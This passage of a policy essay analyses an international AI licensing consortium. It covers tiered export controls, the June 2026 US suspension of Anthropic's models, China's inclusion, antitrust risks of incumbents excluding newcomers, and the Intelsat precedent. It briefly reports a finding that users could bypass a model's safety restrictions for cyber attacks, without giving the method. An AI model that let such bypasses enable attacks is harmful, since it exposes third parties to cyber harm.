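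Countries in the second tier had reason to object. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier, and when the rule came out the European Commission said it was concerned about restrictions on the other 17. Harithas expected bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, and thought Malaysia and India would lose most because they had planned so many data centres. He thought telling a country "you are not allowed to try" was very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win. He predicted that second-tier countries would comply in public while building a modest AI industry beyond American control. He recommended publishing the requirements for moving up and adding an intermediate tier for countries that invested heavily and enforced export controls.

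According to an Al Jazeera report reposted by Grenada Chronicle, the Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply with most of it, so none of this had time to happen. Harithas had thought the administration would probably keep the rule and extend it. The episode shows that a government can abandon a tiered system as quickly as it creates one, but not whether countries in the second tier would have tolerated it.

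Individual deals replaced the old rule. Tech Policy Press' *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* reports that in August 2025, after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios told Asian ministers, "We are ready to make deals under the dealmaker in chief." The State Department also built up Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and critical minerals. Meanwhile, officials decided "on the fly" who could use advanced models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Case-by-case decisions avoided a public ranking of countries, but they were harder to predict. The administration later allowed some Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, though the old rule would probably have prevented those sales because it presumed refusal.

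### Two nuclear precedents

An arrangement that gives some countries more rights than others can last a long time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a device before 1967. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted international inspection of their nuclear material. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Nearly every country belongs to it, and only four countries besides the five have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

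Some countries are dissatisfied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No other country can qualify as a nuclear-weapon state because the cutoff was 1967, and the five recognised states still have their weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

India rejected its place in the lower tier, refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and testing a nuclear device in 1974. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. From 1992, the group's members generally would not supply countries outside the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states unless those countries put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group waived this condition for India. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open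 the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on tests, but it kept its weapons and still did not sign the treaty. Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons, got no waiver.

Defenders of the waiver can say that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection, which decades of exclusion had failed to do. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons saw India get much the same civilian trade while keeping its own. The danger in licensing a first tier of AI developers is that a large country might conclude it can build outside the rules and bargain for admission later. Published conditions that any home state could meet would weaken that incentive. Reserving licences for countries that already had frontier developers, a cut-off like the 1967 date, would strengthen it.

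Tiers of countries would probably be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country can grow rich without nuclear weapons, and most governments have never wanted to pay for them. Near-frontier AI has commercial as well as military uses, so exclusion could cost a country more every year. An excluded country's developers could also learn training methods from published research, although they would still need chips from a few suppliers.

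### The suspension of June 2026

Being in the highest tier, or even in the same country as the developer, does not guarantee access to a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-purpose version of its more powerful model Mythos 5, with extra restrictions on dangerous uses. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive then told the US government about a researcher's finding that users could get round those restrictions and might use Fable for cyber attacks.

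On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. That included American customers, whom the order did not cover.

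Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said the government had shown it only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the faults, and that other public models could find the same faults without any trick. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning. Anthropic does want governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

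On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos to American organisations first and said it was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

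Semafor also reports that US officials had worried about partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is a US treaty ally, was in the first tier of the Diffusion Rule and would be a founder of MacAskill's project. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos in early July, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reposted as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

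If an American licensee had promised the consortium to serve customers in all member countries and to admit inspectors of any nationality, a directive like that of 12 June would have forced it to break the first promise the same evening. The directive could also have forced it to break the second, because a Japanese or German inspector is a foreign national, and even the relaxed terms of 26 June applied only to approved organisations and Anthropic's own staff. No penalty in the licence would have prevented these breaches, and the licensee would not have been at fault.

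The precedent is limited because the order concerned the use of finished models, not training, and the government lifted it after 18 days. Its legal basis is also debatable. Export controls cover things that cross a border, but the weights stayed in the United States and customers abroad used the model over the internet. Reddie describes how the law applies to such services as unsettled. A home state may also sometimes be right to act before an international body can. A safety order that stopped all use of a model would be easier to reconcile with a licence than one that depended on the user's nationality.

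A consortium could ask each home state to promise, before its first licence, that security orders would not apply to inspectors or discriminate between member countries. A government that feared an attack might still break the promise. The consortium could then refuse to renew its developers' licences, but that threat would deter the United States less than it would deter France, because the United States would pay for most of the consortium.

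### What excluded countries could do

Some governments are already trying to depend less on American developers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, mentions an EU package to support home-grown AI and a British industrial group that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Countries can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of such models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Brookings argues that the June embargo labelled allies as adversaries and encouraged them to respond in kind.

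These alternatives might limit how long a small group could keep its advantage. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but largely gave up once similar software was freely available elsewhere. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) draws the comparison but notes two differences: developers can keep their best models on their own computers, and running such models usually takes a data centre. The Carnegie Endowment's Anton Leicht thinks Chinese models will be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but he told Axios for *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no country comes close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make Washington reconsider.

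In a November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These countries have talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The 29 contributors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. They argue that bridge powers must otherwise rely on American or Chinese models or risk falling behind economically and militarily. Countries that rely on those models can lose access to them, as happened seven months after the blueprint.

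The partnership would have a few central research sites, share computing power across borders and divide the benefits according to what members put in. Each part of the case for it has a weak point. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who now work for American companies and might not leave. They estimate that the G7 countries without the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025. If these countries devoted all of it to one training run of 10^27 FLOP, they could finish in about 148 days at full speed. The EU plans five sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would make a large difference, but the chips would in practice be American, so the United States could withhold them. The blueprint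 also projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, although it warns that such estimates are unreliable.

During an exclusive phase, this partnership would break the monopoly. Afterwards, it could apply for a first-tier licence as a single developer with several home states. France and India, for example, might support one applicant instead of competing. Abecassis and colleagues expect that the members' differing interests would make it harder for any of them to withhold a model from the others. Joint ownership would therefore offer some protection against an order like the one in June 2026, as long as no single government controlled all the sites where the model ran. Inspectors would also have to deal with several governments, any of which might refuse them entry.

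A joint application would let the consortium improve regional balance with fewer licences, because one licence would satisfy several countries. Each country would be less likely to finance a secret rival developer if it already had a share in a licensed one.

### Whether to include China early

China is the hardest case because it is the country most able to carry on without a licence. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that it was roughly six months behind the United States, Axios reports. The tenfold training limit worked out earlier would keep licensees between about ten months and two years behind the consortium, depending on how fast methods improved. If China stayed outside and remained only six months behind, its developers would be ahead of every licensee. American and French companies would then be obeying limits that their Chinese competitors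 ignored, and would press the consortium to relax them. The consortium might pull further ahead of China by greatly increasing the size of its own training runs, but this would not help the licensees.

Excluded Chinese companies could also supply countries the consortium had turned away. Including China would remove the most likely alternative supplier, bring at least some Chinese training under inspection, and give Beijing something to lose if it broke the rules. MacAskill wants China to join for similar reasons, and hopes that benefits for outsiders will reduce their motive to steal weights or cut corners on safety.

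Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. That risk is a stronger reason to keep China out of the consortium than to deny its developers a licence. Members might learn how the consortium trained its best model, whereas a licence need not reveal the consortium's methods or weights. The consortium would still have to choose carefully who inspects other licensees, since Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring body to obtain leading developers' technology.

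Licensing a Chinese company raises other objections. The Chinese government could order the company to hand over its weights or use them for military purposes, and inspectors might not be able to tell. The June episode shows that the US government can also overrule a developer, but American companies can dispute such an order in public, as Anthropic did. A licence might also give a Chinese company chips that it could not otherwise buy, narrowing the gap with the consortium. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because he thinks it less likely to turn authoritarian, and a prominent role for China would conflict with that aim.

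How much these dangers matter depends on what China would do without a licence. If it were already training frontier models outside the monopoly, refusing it a licence would deny it little except chips. But refusal could persuade China to start again if it had stopped training to stay in good standing. The case for an early Chinese licence is therefore much stronger once China has halted frontier training and accepted inspection on the same terms as everyone else. Granting a licence before then would reward China for staying outside, much as the nuclear suppliers rewarded India.

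## How early licensees could keep others out

The first developers and countries in would have reasons to keep the group small. They would be selling near-frontier AI in a market closed to almost everyone else, and each later licence would create another competitor. Economists have studied similar situations in other industries since the 1960s. In September 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether leading AI companies would keep others out, after the head of Anthropic asked for legal permission to discuss the pace of development with his rivals.

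### A cartel, a captured regulator or an unbeatable lead

In a cartel, the licensees would agree to limit, for example, how much AI they sell, how quickly they release models or whom they supply. Cartels usually struggle to last because their high prices attract newcomers. A first tier would protect a cartel from newcomers, who would need the consortium's permission to enter the market.

Regulatory capture requires no agreement between licensees. Each could lobby separately, and some might sincerely believe in the stricter entry rules they asked for. The consortium would come to depend on their advice, staff or fees and gradually set conditions that suited them.

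A large enough lead could keep newcomers out even if the consortium were fair and the licensees never coordinated. By the time the field opened to others, the early licensees might have the best engineers, long contracts with chipmakers and most of the large customers. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks other companies will already find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

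If the consortium offered a licence tomorrow to anyone who met its standard, the response would help distinguish a lead from capture or a cartel. Companies that capture had kept out would apply at once, and if there had also been a cartel, they would undercut its prices. If the early licensees had too great a lead, hardly anyone would apply.

Early licensees could keep others out by forming a cartel, lobbying the government, or getting far ahead with better products, and American antitrust law treats these differently. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so it covers cartels. But since a 1961 case about railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby the government, even when they want to hurt a rival. Getting far ahead by making better products is also legal.

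The licence would make it harder for early licensees to build a commanding lead. They would have the same compute limit as newcomers, so they could not spend their profits on ever larger training runs. They could still keep better training methods to themselves. If the efficiency of those methods grew by a factor of 1.5 a year relative to published ones, after three years a newcomer using published methods would need about 3.4 times as much compute to match them.

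### The entrenchment argument

The case for expecting the first licensees to keep others out has five premises.

- Premise 1: First-tier licences are profitable.
- Premise 2: Each new licensee lowers the profits of the existing ones.
- Premise 3: Licensees are few and organised, while those who would gain from new entry are many and scattered.
- Premise 4: Licensees hold much of the safety knowledge that the consortium relies on.
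- Premise 5: The consortium can refuse entry.
- Conclusion: The licensees will try to keep the group closed, and they will often succeed.

Most of this comes from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Stigler listed control over entry among the main favours an industry can seek from the state, along with subsidies, restrictions on substitutes and help in fixing prices. Premise 3 comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that small groups organise more easily because each member has a lot at stake, while members of large groups are tempted to let others do the work.

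Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs sufficiently more. This extends premise 5, because the consortium could exclude newcomers just as well by setting a requirement they could not afford as by refusing them. Premise 4 adds to these theories and matters most in technical fields where few people outside the companies understand the product.

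### What three incumbents would lose

A model published by the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838 shows how much the first licensees would have at stake. Each firm chooses its output, and the price falls linearly as total output, Q, rises, so in suitable units the price is 1 − Q. If the firms have no production costs, one producing q earns q(1 − Q). Given what the others produce, its profit is highest when q = 1 − Q. With n identical firms, Q is nq, so each produces 1/(n+1), the price is also 1/(n+1), and each firm's profit is 1/(n+1)².

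Buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay, is Q²/2.

| Licensees | Profit of each | Profit of the first three together | Buyers' surplus | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.0400 | 0.120 | 0.320 | 0.480 |
| 6 | 0.0204 | 0.061 | 0.367 | 0.490 |

Going from three licensees to six cuts each incumbent's profit by 67%. The three incumbents lose 0.126 in total, while buyers gain 0.086 and the three newcomers gain 0.061, for a net gain of 0.021.

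If one unit is worth $100 billion a year, each incumbent loses about $4.2 billion a year and each newcomer gains $2 billion. With 100 million customers, the average gain per customer is $86. Few people would spend a week lobbying an international body for $86, but a licensee could spend hundreds of millions of dollars to keep the market closed and still be better off. The first newcomer causes more than half of the incumbents' total loss, so incumbents would have good reason to resist even one more licence.

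The same model suggests that licensees would have more reason to keep others out than to form a cartel. If the three licensees agreed to act as a monopoly, they would share a profit of 0.25, giving each about 0.021 more than under competition. Keeping out three newcomers is worth about 0.042 to each of them, twice as much, and they could pursue it through lawful lobbying.

But the case for entry is less clear once training costs are included. The gain to society disappears if each newcomer spends more than about $0.7 billion a year on training. A newcomer could still make money at that cost, since its profit before training is $2 billion, but much of that profit would come from customers it took from the incumbents. Near-frontier runs should cost less than the $6.6 billion projected for a leading run in 2028, though the incumbents might still argue in good faith that more licences would duplicate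 expensive work. However, the model omits some benefits of entry, including better products and a stronger check on the consortium.

Premise 2 depends on how the companies compete. If they sold almost identical models and had plenty of spare chips, they might undercut one another until little profit was left for a newcomer. Cournot's model is more realistic when firms must choose their capacity in advance, as AI companies do when they build data centres.

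The consortium would probably sell its own models too. If it counts as one more equal firm, admitting three newcomers takes the market from four sellers to seven, and the profit of each existing seller, including the consortium, falls by 61%. Unlike an ordinary regulator, the consortium would lose sales by letting in a competitor, so it might not need much persuading to keep the group small.

### Testing the other premises

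Frontier AI has not been reliably profitable, which casts some doubt on premise 1. The American Conservative reports that OpenAI's losses kept growing in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue, and blames the expense of racing other companies. Anthropic has done better, with two consecutive profitable quarters according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). A licence would hold down spending by limiting the size of training runs, but licensees would have to compete with the consortium's stronger model. Whether they made money would depend heavily on what the consortium charged for that model.

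Olson's account of scattered interests fits customers well, but many of the excluded developers would be large and organised. In the Cournot example, a newcomer stands to gain about half as much as each incumbent stands to lose, which is enough to fund a lot of lobbying. Excluded countries could also lobby for their own companies. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some smaller technology companies have already joined lawmakers and regulators in asking whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Customers and not-yet-founded companies would have the least influence.

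Premise 4 is weaker for the consortium than for most regulators, because the consortium would have built more powerful models than the licensees. But it would know less than the licensees about how their products failed in everyday use, and its inspectors might be former colleagues of the people they inspected.

By definition, a first tier requires that the consortium can refuse entry. Licensees would have an easier task than incumbents in an open market, who have to persuade the authorities to close it. This market would start closed, so licensees would only have to persuade the consortium to wait. They could always say that another year of testing would reduce some risk, and they would often be right. If the general opening counted as a major decision under MacAskill's plan, the United States would have enough votes to block it alone.

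There is little empirical research on how AI companies lobby. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts brought up agenda-setting in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. They worried mainly that companies would obtain weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. This is only expert opinion, but it suggests that large companies do not simply want more rules. Licensees might ask for lenient treatment of their existing models and strict conditions for new applicants.

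### The quarrel over pacing

The 2026 dispute is the best available evidence about how leading companies might behave, although the companies involved already compete in an open market.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), which proposed mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in his company's dominance. Trump's former adviser David Sacks later dismissed the idea of a new agency as "a DMV for AI", referring to American vehicle-licensing offices, which are known for their queues. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) says he believes models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such limits.

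On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His plan called for permanent evaluators. It also called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Miller (2026) reports in Law360 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

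Sacks replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." A Townhall column that quotes him adds that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit while a start-up cannot. (Its author, Erick Erickson, says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of the column.)

Trump made almost the opposite objection. He asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The same rules could not both ruin the leading companies and secure their dominance, so which objection is right, if either, depends on what the rules would require.

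### The lawsuit

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A class action is one answer to Olson's problem, because a few people and their lawyers can act for millions who each have little at stake.

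The plaintiffs in the lawsuit usually called the Buist case accept the need to slow AI development for safety but object to competitors arranging it privately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The lawsuit therefore targets a possible cartel and would not address regulatory capture.

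Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They trace the coordination back to July, when leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company might say this because it feared its own technology or because it wanted a cartel. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies reached an agreement rather than merely expressed similar opinions. Altman told Amodei that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption to begin the safety work, which could help either side. No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

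### The exemption bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an antitrust exemption on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it mainly as a defence against distillation, in which foreign companies train their models on the answers of American models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports the bill for similar reasons. It argues that distillation helps Chinese developers stay only months behind and that American companies are not working together to stop it.

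The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers much more than distillation. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. Before such a delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice explaining the risk and the proposed restriction. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

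These conditions would rule out an obvious cartel, but the bill has three weaknesses as a safeguard against entrenchment. It sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The government must keep the notices secret, so a developer harmed by an agreement might never find out about it. And the clause that rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies to information sharing, not to agreements on delay. A boycott of a new company would still have to pass the test of purpose, but the companies boycotting it might argue that they were refusing to supply an unsafe developer. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have covered exchanging information to coordinate delays but did not expressly mention agreements.

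Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the Schiff-Banks bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. The Schiff-Banks bill, like the superintelligence bills, will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that an exemption is necessary. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law already allows genuine safety work. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq notes that the existing model, a 2014 policy on sharing information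 about cyber threats, does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also reject an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision that refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, which the society had argued would lead to unsafe work. Another warns that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

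### Critics on the left and right

Some critics on the left share Amodei's concern about a race but don't want the leading companies to manage it. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

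On the right, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares letting leading AI companies write safety rules to letting established drug makers design the approval process for cheap generics. Its particular concern is restrictions on open models. The American Conservative cites American railway companies, which lobbied for published rates so that no member of their cartel could secretly offer discounts. It argues that embedded evaluators would similarly make it easier to check whether AI companies were keeping an agreement.

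As in the railway comparison, the consortium's inspectors could unintentionally help a first tier of licensees maintain a cartel. A cartel's members are always tempted to cheat, and the inspectors would know exactly how fast each licensee was progressing. If they passed that information to the other licensees, it would be easier for them to detect cheating.

Chinese critics complained that the plan left their country out. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily* describing it as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

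### How much the motives matter

A company that profits from a safety rule can still be right about the danger, but its self-interest makes its word less informative. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI needs to slow down at 50%. If a company would call for a slowdown 80% of the time when this was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the call should raise that person's estimate only to 57%. The consortium should therefore base its entry rules on evidence that outsiders can check, such as investigations of the July attack on Hugging Face, and give little weight to what licensees say about the risks of admitting others.

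Defenders of the proposed rules can also say that the rules would bind the companies asking for them. In November Amodei followed his essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. According to Lawfare, he has also argued for lighter burdens on small companies that do not work at the frontier. That would help most start-ups, but not applicants for a first-tier licence, who would all be working close to the frontier.

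Salop and Scheffman explain why a rule that applies to all firms may not affect them equally. Suppose a new rule adds 0.02 to the unit costs of the first three licensees in the Cournot example, but 0.10 to those of the other three, newcomers who have no approved sites or experienced compliance staff. Each incumbent's profit rises from 0.0204 to 0.0304, or 49%, while each newcomer's falls by 56%. In this example, incumbents gain from any rule that raises newcomers' unit costs by over a third more than it raises incumbents'. If the rule raises everyone's unit costs equally, all six licensees lose profit.

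A fixed cost such as an audit is less worrying than the Townhall column suggests. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture works out at $200 million a year, about a tenth of what each of six licensees would earn in the $100 billion version of the example. A small start-up could not afford that, but it could not afford the training run either.

The effect of a limit on pace depends on how the consortium defines it. Suppose the leading licensee's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a newcomer's scores 50. If each may improve by at most 20% a year and both improve that fast, the newcomer's model will still score half as much after ten years. If the consortium instead sets a ceiling of 120 for everyone, the newcomer can catch up. A common limit like the one Gan's model supports could therefore protect the early licensees or help their rivals. Licensees that wanted only safety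 should be willing to accept a ceiling.

The licensees might also compete fiercely and disagree about policy, as AI companies often do today. That would make a cartel less likely, but they would still share an interest in keeping others out and could lobby together against new licences.

Courts would also have less power over a first tier than over today's companies. If the consortium's licences limited the pace of development or delayed the entry of new companies, the licensees could say they were obeying a rule and had made no agreement with one another. A case like Buist would then be much harder to bring, even if the licensees had suggested the rule.

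## What happened when other monopolies were opened to a few firms first

Governments have opened monopolies to a few firms before, and official rules then often made others wait. International satellites, British telephones, American airlines and American nuclear reactors were all opened long enough ago that we can see who got in first, how long the next entrants waited, who opposed them and what ended the restriction.

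### International satellites

In 1964 the United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his AGI project. GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes Intelsat as essentially an international monopoly. Governments had joined forces because many people thought satellite technology too risky for one private company. Each member country named one investor, usually its state telephone company, which paid for part of the system, used it and shared the earnings. The American investor was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, and nobody else in the United States could buy capacity from Intelsat directly.

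At first, members could not set up rival regional systems, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), relaxed this ban but required a member that wanted separate satellites for international public services to share its plans and consult Intelsat's assembly. The consultation was meant to ensure that the satellites would be technically compatible with Intelsat's and would "avoid significant economic harm" to its system. Purely domestic satellites needed only the technical check, and military satellites needed neither check. The assembly had six months to respond, and its findings were only recommendations.

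Nobody had defined significant economic harm. In a 1985 order, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that the negotiators had picked "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any". The FCC therefore proposed a test based on Intelsat's expected return on its investments. For example, if government bonds paid 8% and investors in a business like Intelsat's normally wanted 12%, a 13% return under competition would mean no harm. A 10% return would mean real but not significant harm, and a return below 8% might mean significant harm, because investors could earn more from the bonds without taking any risk.

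Intelsat's way of measuring harm was much less favourable to private rivals than to its members' telephone companies. *Lost in Space*, a critical 1990 article by Hahn and Kroszner, reports that Intelsat counted roughly one lost circuit for every circuit planned on a private system, even if that system offered services that Intelsat did not. When its members' telephone companies wanted regional systems for Europe, the Arab countries or the area around Indonesia, Intelsat found the harm negligible. Some of that difference may have been justified. The Indonesian system, for example, linked remote places that would have been uneconomical to connect through Intelsat.

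Six American companies had applications pending at the FCC to run international satellite systems separate from Intelsat. They filed them between March 1983 and May 1985, beginning with Orion, according to JAXA's copy of the FCC's order. In *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, Reagan (1984) declared such systems "required in the national interest" but promised to consult Intelsat about them. The FCC gave its conditional approval on 25 July 1985 (Schwartz, 1986, *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*).

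The approval left out the most valuable business. The newcomers could carry television and private company networks, but not traffic that connected with the public telephone network. According to another extract published by JAXA, the FCC wanted to protect Intelsat's revenue from ordinary calls. Operators had to write the ban into every lease. Customers with their own switchboards had to set them to block such calls, and a company official had to certify this under oath. Hahn and Kroszner point out that the ban reached well beyond telephone companies. A private satellite operator could not run a firm's internal network if employees could use the same phones to call other businesses. A first-tier licence might likewise be worth little if the consortium kept the most profitable uses of AI for itself.

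#### Delay and opposition

Intelsat's members tried to keep customers away from the newcomers. In 1984 they adopted a resolution calling on one another "to refrain from entering into any arrangements" that might lead to separate systems outside the control of the state telephone companies. American law made such a boycott more effective because, according to the text reproduced by IPMall, the Secretary of State could not begin consulting Intelsat about a system until at least one foreign authority had authorised it.

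GAO found that many of Intelsat's investors were also the regulators who decided which satellites could serve their countries, so a competitor might need permission from one of Intelsat's part-owners. Satellite companies told GAO that some authorities approved ground stations only if they used Intelsat, while others charged prohibitive fees or refused access to radio frequencies. The consortium would have the same conflict of interest if it sold its own models.

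The members had a serious argument that new carriers could take enough traffic from the busiest routes that Intelsat might have to charge more elsewhere. Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, in rich and poor countries alike. Goldschmidt notes in *The Entry of New Satellite Carriers in International Telecommunications* that only one applicant, PanAmSat, had designed its service mainly for developing countries, while the others would mostly serve the United States and Western Europe. Hahn and Kroszner reply that Intelsat's pricing had not really benefited developing countries.

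PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988, four years after it applied, and two years later it was still the only private American company competing directly with Intelsat. In July 1989 Intelsat's members found that the plans of Orion, another applicant, would cause significant economic harm. Hahn and Kroszner describe Intelsat's approval as compulsory, but Orion went ahead after the American and British governments promised that its services would not grow beyond what it had already requested. The finding therefore served more to extract concessions than to block Orion. Orion's first satellite reached orbit in November 1994, more than eleven years after the company applied, though it also had to raise the money to build the satellite.

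Intelsat also added up the estimated harm from all the newcomers. By 1990 the total was close to 10%, and many members wanted to refuse further systems at about that level. Under such a limit, early entrants would have used up the allowance and excluded later ones without lobbying anyone.

#### Relaxing the limits

The American government and the FCC raised the limits on telephone traffic in stages, as Intelsat gradually accepted that its rivals could carry more without harming it significantly. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, Quello supported one of these changes, with restrictions due to expire in January 1997, but regretted that the FCC had not asked for public comment. An FCC order numbered 1996 still limited how many circuits a company could use on separate systems. The government planned to remove all its remaining restrictions on connections to the public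 network by 1 January 1997, about twelve years after Reagan's decision.

By then PanAmSat was established and wanted protection itself. The FCC's *Satellite Licensing* (1996) abolished the distinction between American satellites licensed for domestic and for international services. PanAmSat supported the change in principle but asked for a "transition" period in which domestic operators would need specific approval before selling international services. It argued that those operators could begin serving routes to the south at once, whereas its own satellites were badly placed to serve the United States. GE, which ran domestic satellites, argued that international operators had the advantage because they had better relationships with foreign governments. The FCC found neither argument persuasive and opened both markets without delay.

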